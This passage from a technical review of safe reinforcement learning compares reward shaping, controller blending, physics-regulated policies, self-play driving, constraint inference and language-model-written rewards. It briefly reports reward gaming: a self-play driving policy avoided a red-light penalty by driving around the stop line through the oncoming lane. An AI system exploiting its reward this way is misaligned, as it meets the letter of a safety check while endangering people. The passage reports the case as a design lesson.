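Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, which they would not do with an arbitrary bonus. If the task never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. If the task does end, the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state. In either case, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. This change is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

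The condition on final states matters for safety. Suppose Φ measures how far the car has travelled and keeps its value after a crash. A trip that ends in a crash then keeps its reward for distance, which can change the ranking of policies. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists zero potential in all final states as a requirement for the guarantee.

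Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that other bonuses are not always harmful. Some methods preserve the best policy by subtracting the bonus again before the episode ends, or by correcting it with the agent's own value estimates.

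In Q-learning with a table, the designer's guess can serve as a starting estimate that data then correct. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that, for the usual ways of choosing actions, adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting every estimate Q(s, a) at Φ(s) instead of zero. In the earlier crash example, the agent's estimates stayed at zero until it hit the wall. Suppose an engineer now sets Φ to −100 for states close to the wall and to zero elsewhere. With a learning rate of 0.1 and almost no discounting, the agent's first move into one of those states lowers its estimate for that move to about −10, without a crash. If the state is harmless, later experience gradually replaces the −100.

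Data can also revise the potential. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policy stays the same even if Φ changes during learning. Each step must use the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma warns that replaying old experience breaks the cancellation if the algorithm updates only one of these potentials.

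However, the theorem also limits what shaping can do for safety. The agent in the earlier example tailgates because it earns 8 points for arriving early and loses only 5 for breaking the stopping-distance inequality. If the penalty is turned into a potential, with Φ = −5 whenever the gap is too short, then, ignoring discounting, the agent loses 5 points when it gets too close and recovers them when it drops back or arrives, so tailgating earns the full 8 points. Potential-based shaping can help an agent find the best policy sooner, even when the task reward makes a dangerous policy the best one.

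The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, because the agent could then choose well by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would have little need for learning, so designers use estimates. For a robot crossing a grid, where each attempted move succeeds about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A poor estimate can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful states, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling, which is useful when the right scale is unknown.

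Some safety rewards do not have the potential-based form. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) expresses safety rules as logical formulas, such as a minimum distance from every hazard. A neural network predicts the next state, and the agent earns 1 point if that predicted state satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Because the agent keeps the point whatever it does next, it could in principle earn more by waiting in a safe place than by finishing its task.

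In simulated navigation tasks, System III satisfied 95% of its constraints and earned 75% of the return of unconstrained PPO. TRPO, an algorithm related to PPO, satisfied 83% and earned 61% when combined with a Lagrange multiplier. Barez and colleagues ignored the environment's own reward and included closeness to the goal in the formula, so these results provide little evidence about adding a safety bonus to an existing reward. The paper's summary also lists a return of 0.15 for PPO with a multiplier, but its detailed results for that method average about 0.53.

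### Adding to a controller or blending with it

Engineers can also give the agent a controller that already works. In a residual policy, the system carries out the sum of two actions:

a = a_prior + a_learned

If the learned part starts near zero, the system initially behaves like the prior controller. The agent then has to learn only to correct the controller's errors, such as those caused by a model that leaves out friction. But adding the two outputs does not limit the size of the correction, so a badly trained policy can override a good controller.

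Blending instead gives the prior controller a weight β between 0 and 1:

a = β a_prior + (1 − β) a_learned

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle. The prior controller chooses −3 m/s² and the learned policy +2 m/s², so the blended action is 2 − 5β. With β = 0.8, the car brakes at 2 m/s². With β = 0.4, it holds its speed, which is the least cautious action that still lets it stop in time. Any lower weight makes the car accelerate and leaves it unable to stop in time. With β = 0.3, it accelerates at 0.5 m/s², and half a second later it has 39.9 m left and needs 41 m to stop.

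Even with full weight on the controller, the car can brake too weakly. On the wet road, it must brake at its maximum of 4 m/s² from 50 m, but the controller commands only 3 m/s². Averaging can also turn two safe actions into a dangerous one. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, weighting them equally sends the car straight at it.

Tian and colleagues give blending a more formal justification. They show that the average blended action is the one that minimises

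‖a − a_learned‖² + [β/(1 − β)] ‖a − a_prior‖²

where a_learned is the learned policy's average action and the distances are scaled by how much its actions vary. The prior controller therefore pulls on the learned policy with a strength that depends on β. At β = 0.9, the pull is 9 times as strong as that of the learned policy, and at β = 0.4 it is two-thirds as strong.

Knowledge can guide the agent in a similar way during training alone. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, trained several networks to imitate a human driver and then penalised the agent for choosing actions very different from theirs. The networks tend to disagree in situations the driver never demonstrated, and the method then accepts a wider range of actions. The agent's sample efficiency was 60% better than SAC's in a simulated left turn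 across traffic and a simulated roundabout. This guidance weakens where the knowledge is uncertain, whereas Tian and colleagues designed theirs to weaken where the agent has learned enough.

### A weight that depends on the state

Tian and colleagues call their method RL-AR, for reinforcement learning with adaptive regularization. Its prior controller uses model predictive control. At every step, it searches for the best plan over a fixed number of future steps, subject to safety limits on each predicted state, and carries out only the first action. A second, model-free agent learns by SAC. A small network called the focus module sets the weight β(s) based on the current state.

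Before learning begins, the team trains the focus module to output a weight close to 1 in every state, so the prior controller makes almost all the decisions. The module then adjusts the weight to maximise the critic's estimate of the blended action's value:

β(s) ← the β in [0, 1] that maximises Q(s, β a_prior + (1 − β) a_learned)

Tian and colleagues' method learns the prior controller's weight, β, from stored experience. It does not count visits to each state, but states that appear often in that experience change the weight more than rare ones. In an unfamiliar state, β should stay near 1, leaving the prior controller in charge. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learned policy converges to a unique best policy, the optimal β is 0, so an imperfect controller does not limit the final result. The controller's safety limits then also eventually stop influencing what the system does.

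The team tested RL-AR in four simulations: two models of blood glucose, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. The second glucose model is harder, with two hormones to inject and 11 hidden variables. In each simulation, the prior controller's model had the wrong parameters. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes over five runs. An episode failed as soon as the system left its safe bounds.

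| Method | Glucose | Glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual policy | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100 | 21.8 |
| SEditor (learns to edit unsafe actions) | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

CPO, SEditor and SAC had no access to the prior model in these runs. Pretraining them in a simulator built from that model made them fail less often, but only SEditor stopped failing altogether, and only on the simpler glucose task. After training, RL-AR earned higher returns than the prior controller on all four tasks. It also beat SAC on three and was competitive with it on the cart-pole.

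The prior controller never failed in these four tests either, so the results show that RL-AR can improve on a safe controller without losing its safety, but not that it can make an unsafe controller safe. A further experiment came closer to testing that by varying how fast insulin left the simulated patient's blood and how fast its effect faded. If both are slower than the model assumes, an earlier dose is still working when the controller gives the next one.

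RL-AR tolerated large errors, failing only when both rates were at or below 37.5% of the values in the controller's model. The prior controller caused all the failures, and they stopped once the agent had learned enough to correct it. This is the self-correction that advocates of guidance hope for, but the agent learned from failures that could have killed a real patient. Tian and colleagues set out to solve problems in which no failure is acceptable, even on the first attempt. Their tests also changed only the numbers in the model, and an effect missing from its equations could be harder to correct.

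### Building physics into the policy, reward and network

Phy-DRL puts the same physical model to use in three places. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a linear approximation of the system:

next state = A s + B a + f(s, a)

Here s is the deviation from the target state, A and B are known matrices, and f is the unknown model mismatch. The policy is residual, and its prior controller is F s, where the matrix F comes from the linear model.

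The second part is a reward derived from a safety requirement. Engineers use the model to compute a matrix P and define L(s) = sᵀPs, a measure of distance from the target. The states with L(s) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, called the safety envelope, that lies entirely within the safety limits. At each step, the agent receives

r = L(next state predicted by the model under the prior controller alone) − L(actual next state)

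The reward is positive when the system ends up closer to the target than the model predicted. Designers can add another term for performance goals such as saving energy.

This reward leads to a short safety proof. Engineers choose F and P so that, according to the linear model, the prior controller shrinks L to at most αL(s) in one step, for some α between 0 and 1. If the reward is at least α − 1, then

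L(actual next state) ≤ αL(s) + (1 − α) ≤ 1

so a system that starts inside the envelope stays inside it. With α = 0.8 and L(s) = 0.9, for example, the model predicts a value of at most 0.72. A reward of −0.2, the lowest allowed, corresponds to an actual value of at most 0.92, which is still inside.

The third part edits the neural networks. A vehicle's throttle command for preventing skids should depend on its forward speed and angular velocity but not on the direction it is facing. Cao and colleagues supply the network with products of the state variables and remove the links that would let irrelevant variables affect the throttle output. They also restrict the activation functions so that those variables cannot affect it through a later layer. Training therefore cannot make the throttle command depend on them.

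In the cart-pole test, the team deliberately used a poor model that ignored friction and was accurate only for small angles. After 75,000 training steps, Phy-DRL kept the system inside the envelope from every starting point they tested within it. The prior controller alone and a purely learned policy were each safe from a much smaller set of starting points.

The team also compared four policies on a four-legged robot, on snowy and wet ground, at two speeds each. After 10⁶ training steps, Phy-DRL stayed within the safety limits in all four conditions, and within the stricter envelope at the lower speed on each surface. The purely learned policy violated the limits in every condition, even after 10⁷ steps. These two policies differed in their controllers, rewards and networks, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered.

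Phy-DRL's guarantee requires the reward to be at least α − 1 at every step, which training encourages but does not ensure. In the cart-pole experiment, the condition held in the final training episode, which is evidence about the trained policy but does not protect the system earlier in training. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition would require tests covering the whole envelope, which is not yet practical. They also acknowledge that if the model mismatch is large, there may be no policy that keeps the system inside the envelope.

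### A risk estimate for power grids

Power grids pose a different problem because the operator has many possible actions. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) use prior knowledge to narrow the choices of an agent that changes the connections between power lines to prevent overloads. Like the operators' rule described earlier, the method leaves the grid unchanged until the most heavily loaded line reaches a threshold.

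Before training the policy, they simulate many actions in hazardous situations and train a neural network to predict the highest line load one step after each action. They then freeze this network. When the grid is in danger, it ranks the available actions by predicted load and keeps the K lowest. The policy chooses among these with probability

π(a) ∝ exp[score(a) − w · load(a)/τ]

where score(a) is the learned policy's preference, w is the strength of the prior and τ controls how sharply it distinguishes between actions. The factor exp[−load(a)/τ] has the same form as the Gibbs distribution in physics, hence the name Gibbs prior. Suppose w = 1 and τ = 0.1, and two actions have predicted loads of 90% and 110% of capacity. The prior then favours the first by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the learned policy can overrule it with a strong enough preference. But it cannot choose an action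 that missed the initial cut, so the method combines soft guidance with a hard restriction. On the two larger grids, K was 512, less than 1% of the actions.

Dogoulis and Cordy compared their method with ordinary PPO and with a stronger, slower alternative. On the two smaller grids, the alternative was a search that simulated every candidate action one step ahead. On the largest, it was a specialised agent adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition.

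| Grid | Possible actions | Reward: PPO | Reward: Gibbs prior | Reward: stronger alternative | Decision time: Gibbs prior | Decision time: stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 106,856 | 127,823 | 127,823 | 0.03 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 120,541 | 149,963 | 158,549 | 0.92 ms | 184 ms |
| 118 substations | 73,357 | 23,831 | 84,644 | 137,421 | 32 ms | 81 ms |

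On the smallest grid, the agent with the Gibbs prior kept the power on for the whole test week in all five test episodes. On the largest, where a simulated attacker disconnected up to three lines at a time, it lasted an average of 435 five-minute steps, or about 36 hours. PPO lasted about 9 hours and the specialised agent about 60. The prior clearly improved the agent's decisions, but the result was still far from safe operation. One limitation is that the prior accounts only for the next step, and an action that relieves a line now may cause trouble an hour later. Another is that the agent could make only one change at a time, while the benchmark allowed several.

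### Recovering a guarantee

Advocates of hard limits can object that good results in simulation guarantee nothing, and that a safety rule which data can override may fail when it is most needed. They are right about several of these methods. Ng and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that this policy is safe or that the agent will avoid accidents while searching for it. System III rewards compliance but does not enforce it, and the Gibbs prior comes with no proof that its predictions are right.

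RL-AR has a theorem about the early stages of training, but it is weak protection. Tian and colleagues prove that the difference in expected return between the blended policy and the prior controller is at most

C (1 − β(s)) |a_learned − a_prior|

When β(s) is close to 1, a bad learned action therefore reduces the return by only a limited amount. But C grows with the number of states and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The theorem also limits only an average, as a cost budget does.

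SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, has a stronger guarantee because it checks each learned action before using it. It adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes the learned action; otherwise, it switches to the prior policy. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, it would accept an action with an estimated future cost of 12 but reject one with an estimate of 16.

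The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the system behaves. This penalty shrinks as data accumulate, so SOOPER can try actions it would previously have rejected. SOOPER also trains the policy inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only a conservative estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect, so it learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely do better. The paper proves that the policy eventually approaches the best one that satisfies the constraint, so the prior policy does not permanently limit performance.

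The safety theorem limits only expected cost, and the limit holds in every training episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that engineers choose. The theorem requires the prior policy to stay within the budget under every model that engineers consider plausible at the start. The real system must be among those models, must respond smoothly to changes in state and action, and must have random disturbances of a known type.

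Like the SeC-Learning Machine, *Real-DRL* (Mao and Cai, 2025) pairs a learning agent with a physics-based teacher. Its teacher updates its own control policy in real time to handle situations the designers did not foresee. Safety assurance again comes from a separate component, much as advocates of hard limits recommend.

Both designs need a safe fallback. An emergency brake can work for a car, and a cautious dosing rule might work for a patient. On the simulated grid with 118 substations, even the specialised agent lost control after an average of two and a half days, so it could not serve as a safe prior policy there.

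## The case for learning safety from data at scale

Shields and guided learning both depend on engineers who already know how to keep the system safe. Some researchers doubt that anyone knows this well enough for hard problems. They would have the policy learn what is dangerous from experience, most of it simulated. In their view, hand-written knowledge helps a system early on but limits it later.

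### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton observes that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. He writes that this always helps in the short term, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and the breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of applying more computation to search and learning.

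The argument rests on the falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding knowledge, but far more power soon becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake theirs. Sutton argues that adding knowledge also hinders progress, because it takes time away from general methods and tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He accepts that using knowledge and using computation need not conflict in principle.

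The examples in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, a program based on massive search defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs had similar success 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play.

These examples apply only partly to safety. A chess program can practise in an exact simulator and lose any number of games without harm, but driving has no exact simulator and crashes cause real damage. The "short term" in which knowledge helps includes the period when an untrained policy causes most of its accidents, so Sutton's argument gives little reason to leave knowledge out of early training. It does count against knowledge that stays in place and limits what further experience can achieve, as a fixed shield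 does.

### Driving learned by self-play

The best evidence for this view in a safety-critical task comes from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy without human driving data, using self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. The policy controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in 38,400 worlds in Gigaflow, a simulator the team built, with up to 150 road users in each world. The run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $8,000, based on the team's figure of under $5 per million km.

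The agents learned to merge without a hand-written rule. They were tested on a motorway with all but one lane blocked. After 100 million simulated training steps, they left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, they sometimes merged from the far lane, and after 100 billion, every car got through without an incident.

The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks it had not trained on. It scored 93 against 90 on the standard test routes of CARLA, a driving simulator, and 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic. On Waymax, which also uses recorded traffic, it scored 99.2 on the team's own measure, where the best earlier system could have scored at most 94.3. In Gigaflow itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give about 829,000 km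 per police-reported crash for American drivers and 24,800 km per crash in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco.

The comparison makes the policy look safer than it is. For the long test, the team removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, used regular traffic lights and limited each world to 50 cars. They set every driver's preferences to cautious and added a hand-written safety margin by making each car appear 10 cm larger on every side. All the other drivers were also copies of the policy. On Waymax, where the other drivers were not copies, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenarios. The team judged only five of these both avoidable and the policy's fault, but that is five in 98 hours of driving, compared with one incident of any kind in 17.5 years among copies. Noisy recorded data and erratic simulated traffic explain some of the gap.

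*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence on familiar partners. In 1,000 difficult scenarios, its self-play policy scored 59 out of 100 among drivers trained the same way and between 37 and 47 among seven other kinds of traffic. The paper also found that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve the standard nuPlan test, so a high score is weak evidence of skill in traffic. Its best planner was a hybrid in which hand-written rules proposed 15 plans at each step and the learned policy took over only if all of them were unacceptable. This reverses Simplex, in which the simple controller handles emergencies. The hybrid beat the learned policy alone in 15 of 16 combinations of scenario set and traffic.

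### The knowledge that remains

The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic has nine terms, which cover reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position, forward progress, reversing, red lights and time. They randomized most of the weights across agents so that training would include both reckless and timid drivers. They also kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less, because an agent that discounts later rewards might otherwise learn that running the light yields more reward than waiting.

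An attempt to build a similar system shows how much depends on such choices. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. Their reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA and their training environment define a violation differently.

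The Tartu policy scored 29 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93. Its network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of experience instead of 9,500, so more computation might close much of the gap. But scale alone seems unlikely to teach the policy to give way when it should. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road marked with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one encounter. The policy trained alongside copies of itself, and any consistent convention prevents crashes among copies, so training doesn't favour the one human drivers use.

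Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used data instead of rules to supply the convention. Their reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the policy for straying from that network's choices. Among replayed human drivers, the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation-based system trained on 52 days of driving. Using 30 hours of driving instead of 30 minutes did not reduce at-fault collisions further. However, the replayed drivers could not react to the policy, and on 200 especially difficult scenarios the rate was still above 2%. The method supports Sutton only in part, because it is a form of soft guidance and a little human knowledge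 still helped after some 60 years of simulated experience.

Other successors have extended the approach to cameras. Trial and error with a large image-processing network is too slow, so *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small teacher that received the exact positions of everything nearby. A camera-based student then learned to copy the teacher. The student scored 38.5 out of 100 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. Three months later, a team at Xiaomi reached 46.6 with *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose teacher also learned without human demonstrations. The team has tried this teacher on a small fleet in real traffic.

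On another benchmark, *DriveZero* scored 95.3, above the 94.8 of the recorded human drivers. Its advantage came from speed, as it scored 92.5 for progress against the humans' 87.5, but it scored slightly lower for avoiding collisions, at 99.2 against 100. Its reward is also partly hand-written, with penalties for serious events and six scores for driving quality.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

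If people find it hard to write down the rules they follow, an algorithm might recover them from behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts with expert demonstrations and looks for the constraints that explain them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging on a motorway, where a safe gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. The algorithm looks for a cost function for which the best policy in the resulting constrained Markov decision process behaves like the expert. Most methods alternate between planning under the current constraints and updating those constraints. On a grid, for example, the agent first plans the shortest route to its goal. If the expert took a longer one, the algorithm forbids the cells that only the agent crossed, and the agent plans again. This continues until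 the two routes match.

Constraints are hard to learn from demonstrations because many sets of constraints fit the same demonstrations. A driver who never goes above 100 km/h may be obeying a limit or saving fuel. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual remedy is to assume the reward is known and infer only the constraints. Someone then has to supply the reward, and an error in it will produce a false constraint.

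Even when the reward is known, demonstrations may not reveal every constraint. Many methods assume that an expert takes each permitted route with a probability proportional to exp(reward), and never takes a forbidden one. Suppose there are three ways home: a main road with reward 1, a short cut past a school with reward 3, and a slow detour over an old bridge with reward −3. The expert takes the main road on all ten observed trips. If every route were permitted, the model would give that choice a probability of only 12% per trip, so the ten trips are strong evidence that the short cut is forbidden. Ruling out the short cut raises the probability to 98%. Forbidding the bridge as well raises it to 100%, but ten trips are too few to reveal that difference. If the main road closes, the agent will need to know whether the bridge is unsafe for cars or merely slow.

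Different constraints can also fit the same demonstrations but differ in other situations. Suppose the experts follow other cars at a steady 20 m/s and never come closer than 40 m. They may be keeping their full stopping distance, v²/(2b) with a braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s², or a two-second gap. Both rules give 40 m at that speed, but at 30 m/s the stopping-distance rule requires 90 m and the two-second rule requires 60 m.

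*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo et al., 2022) proposes a method that learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate. An agent could then obey every plausible constraint, but its uncertainty would make it more cautious, just as a shield is more cautious when it allows for a wet road.

### How many clean trips are enough

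A policy that has learned safety from data, with no proof behind it, needs data to show that it is safe. Suppose each trip fails independently with probability p. The chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Thirty clean test episodes, as in the quadrotor benchmark described earlier, therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Showing that a car fails on fewer than one trip in a million takes about three million clean trips. A test fleet of 100 cars, each making ten trips a day, would need more than eight years to complete them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trips, and retraining the policy restarts the count, because the earlier trips tested a different policy. Trips on the same roads in the same weather are not fully independent,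 so the real requirement is higher.

Hard limits also need evidence, but only for a narrower claim. Engineers can measure a car's braking on a wet road in an afternoon, whereas the failure rate of a whole policy depends on every situation it might encounter.

Advocates of scale reply that the trips can take place in simulation. At 10 km each, three million trips total 30 million km, which Gigaflow can simulate in just over four hours for about $150. A simulator can also make rare dangers common. In Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulations, up to 5% of agents were occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

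However, simulated trips bound only the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose one real trip in 10,000 involves an emergency stop on ice, the policy always crashes when that happens, and the simulator has no ice. These crashes occur on 100 of every million real trips but never in the simulator, however long the test runs.

The simulator is therefore prior knowledge, and it can be wrong in the same way as a shield. Gigaflow varies how strongly each car can accelerate but caps braking at 5 m/s² for all of them, the same figure as in the stopping-distance example. A policy that has learned to rely on that figure will brake too late on a wet road, even after training on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

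Varying such quantities during training often helps. Sisask and colleagues varied steering and acceleration by up to 10% and did not give the policy the changed values. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA. A policy may also learn to estimate grip from how the car responds, which a fixed shield cannot do. But engineers still choose the range, and the Tartu team varied the friction coefficient only between 0.7 and 1.3, which leaves out ice.

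The rarer failures become, the more the measured rate depends on details of the simulator. Once Gigaflow's policies seldom crashed, bugs accounted for most of the remaining incidents. For example, the software counted a vehicle as leaving the road when it crossed a gap of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes. The team found these bugs by watching videos of the incidents, so this method would have missed any bug that kept a crash from being recorded.

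## The case for taking knowledge from language models

A simulator without ice doesn't cover icy roads, and neither does a shield built for dry ones, but driving manuals and accident reports contain a lot of advice about driving on ice. Large language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, including documents like these, and some researchers want to use them as a source of prior knowledge for reinforcement learning.

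The case for using language models starts from the fact that people keep much of their operating knowledge in words. On some power networks, operators may change a transformer's setting only a few times a day, and may switch certain capacitors only during set hours because the work is done by hand. An engineer can turn each rule into a penalty or a mask but has to start again with every new rule, whereas a language model can take the rule as written. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to accidents, which may be absent from a robot's records but are easy for its operators to describe.

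Other knowledge is hard to code. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriveVLM-RL* that any measure based on distance can give the same value for a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road, although a driver should respond to them very differently. A vision-language model can describe the difference.

Language models are slow, however, and sometimes produce false answers that sound certain. Huang and colleagues put the delay at 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer, whereas a car's controller needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 to 40 m before the answer arrives. Most designs therefore keep the model out of the fast control loop. Some use only a rule, reward function or constraint that the model writes once and that then stays fixed. Others query the model about each new situation, but only during training or for decisions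 that can wait.

### What the model supplies

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts these systems by the language model's role: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker or generator. For safety, it is more useful to sort them by what the model provides, because that largely determines whether the finished system still depends on the model.

Language models had an early success in writing reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description, and asked for 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained a policy on each one, then returned the best candidate to GPT-4 with a summary of how each reward term had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. It did this for five rounds in each of five independent runs. The resulting rewards beat those of human experts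 on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. *Text2Reward* (2023) reported similar or better results than expert-written code on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. In both cases, the finished policy runs without the language model. But Eureka trained up to 400 policies per task and chose among them using a known score for success, so the method suits a simulator far better than a real machine.

Reward code that a language model writes in a single attempt is often faulty. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that in small grid worlds the code tended either to misread the simulator's data or to reward the agent repeatedly for intermediate steps, much like the bonus that made Klassen's agent walk back and forth. When the team returned the code to the model with a diagnosis from a short trial run, success on a task with a key and a locked door reached 97.6%, compared with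 2.3% without shaping. On a task where the agent had to avoid lava, the model's first reward lowered success from 64% to 38%, and revision raised it only to 54%. None of these rewards has the potential-based form, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover them.

The model can also score situations as the agent reaches them, instead of writing a formula for the reward. The system needs these scores only during training. *DriveVLM-RL* works this way, and *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses small local models to shape the reward for highway driving. Training takes millions of steps, so querying a model at every step requires a lot of computation. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Ren and Xing that reduces the number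 of queries by consulting GPT-4 only when physical measures, such as the time to collision, leave a case ambiguous.

Actions suggested by a language model can steer exploration towards sensible behaviour. *LA-RL* (2025) uses them for highway driving and passes the chosen action to a planner with control barrier functions, so a bad suggestion does not directly control the car. The system can drop the language model after training if the suggestions affect only what the policy learns, but not if they are part of the policy's input. HCRMP, another driving system that Azarafza and colleagues describe, feeds the policy hints from a language model and stores them in memory so that the fast controller can work between the model's slower answers.

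Some designs rely on the language model to make high-level decisions during operation. In *SafeDrive* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 reads a description of each scene and chooses whether to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. *SafeDrive* uses no reinforcement learning. A language model can also write the decision rules in advance. In *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it wrote driving tactics, turned them into a decision tree in Python, and revised the tree after reading reports of simulated crashes. The tree then controls the car without the language model, and an engineer can read and correct it.

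Finally, the model can supply constraints. It may translate a traffic rule into temporal logic so that a formal check can enforce it, or write the cost function for a constrained learning problem. Xue and colleagues use a language model to write the cost function in PROCO, a method for learning from recorded data that contain few or no unsafe events. Such data can mislead an agent because they include states that look safe but lead inevitably to unsafe ones. Suppose a test driver always takes over before a crash. The records may then show the car travelling at 20 m/s with a 30 m gap and no crash, although it needs 40 m to stop.

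PROCO first gives a language model the meaning of each state variable and a description of the danger. It asks for code that returns 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest, and that also flags states near the danger as a precaution. PROCO then tests the code on up to 100 known unsafe samples, all of which the code should flag, and on the safe data, where it may flag only a limited share. If the code fails either test, the model receives the results and tries again.

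The system also learns a model of how the machine moves, and uses it to simulate what might follow from the recorded states. Leaving out discounting, it then estimates the danger of each action by

danger(s, a) = max{h(s), min danger(s′, a′)}

where h(s) is high if the code flags state s, s′ is the next state, and the minimum is over the next actions a′. An action is dangerous if the state is already unsafe or if every later choice leads to trouble. A shield's backward computation finds the same kind of doomed state exactly, whereas PROCO estimates it from data. In the example, the simulated car hits the obstacle whatever it does, so the 30 m gap now counts as dangerous.

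PROCO has a language model write code that describes the danger, and needs the model only before training. Xue and colleagues tested it on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing the unsafe events from the data. FISOR, an existing algorithm, met their safety threshold on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO, but its average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Safety was worse when the team didn't ask the language model to be cautious or didn't test its code on data. Because FISOR alone had no description of the danger, the comparison shows the value of supplying one, not of having a language model write it. An engineer could write "distance to obstacle below 0.3 m" in a minute.

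### Planning voltage a day ahead

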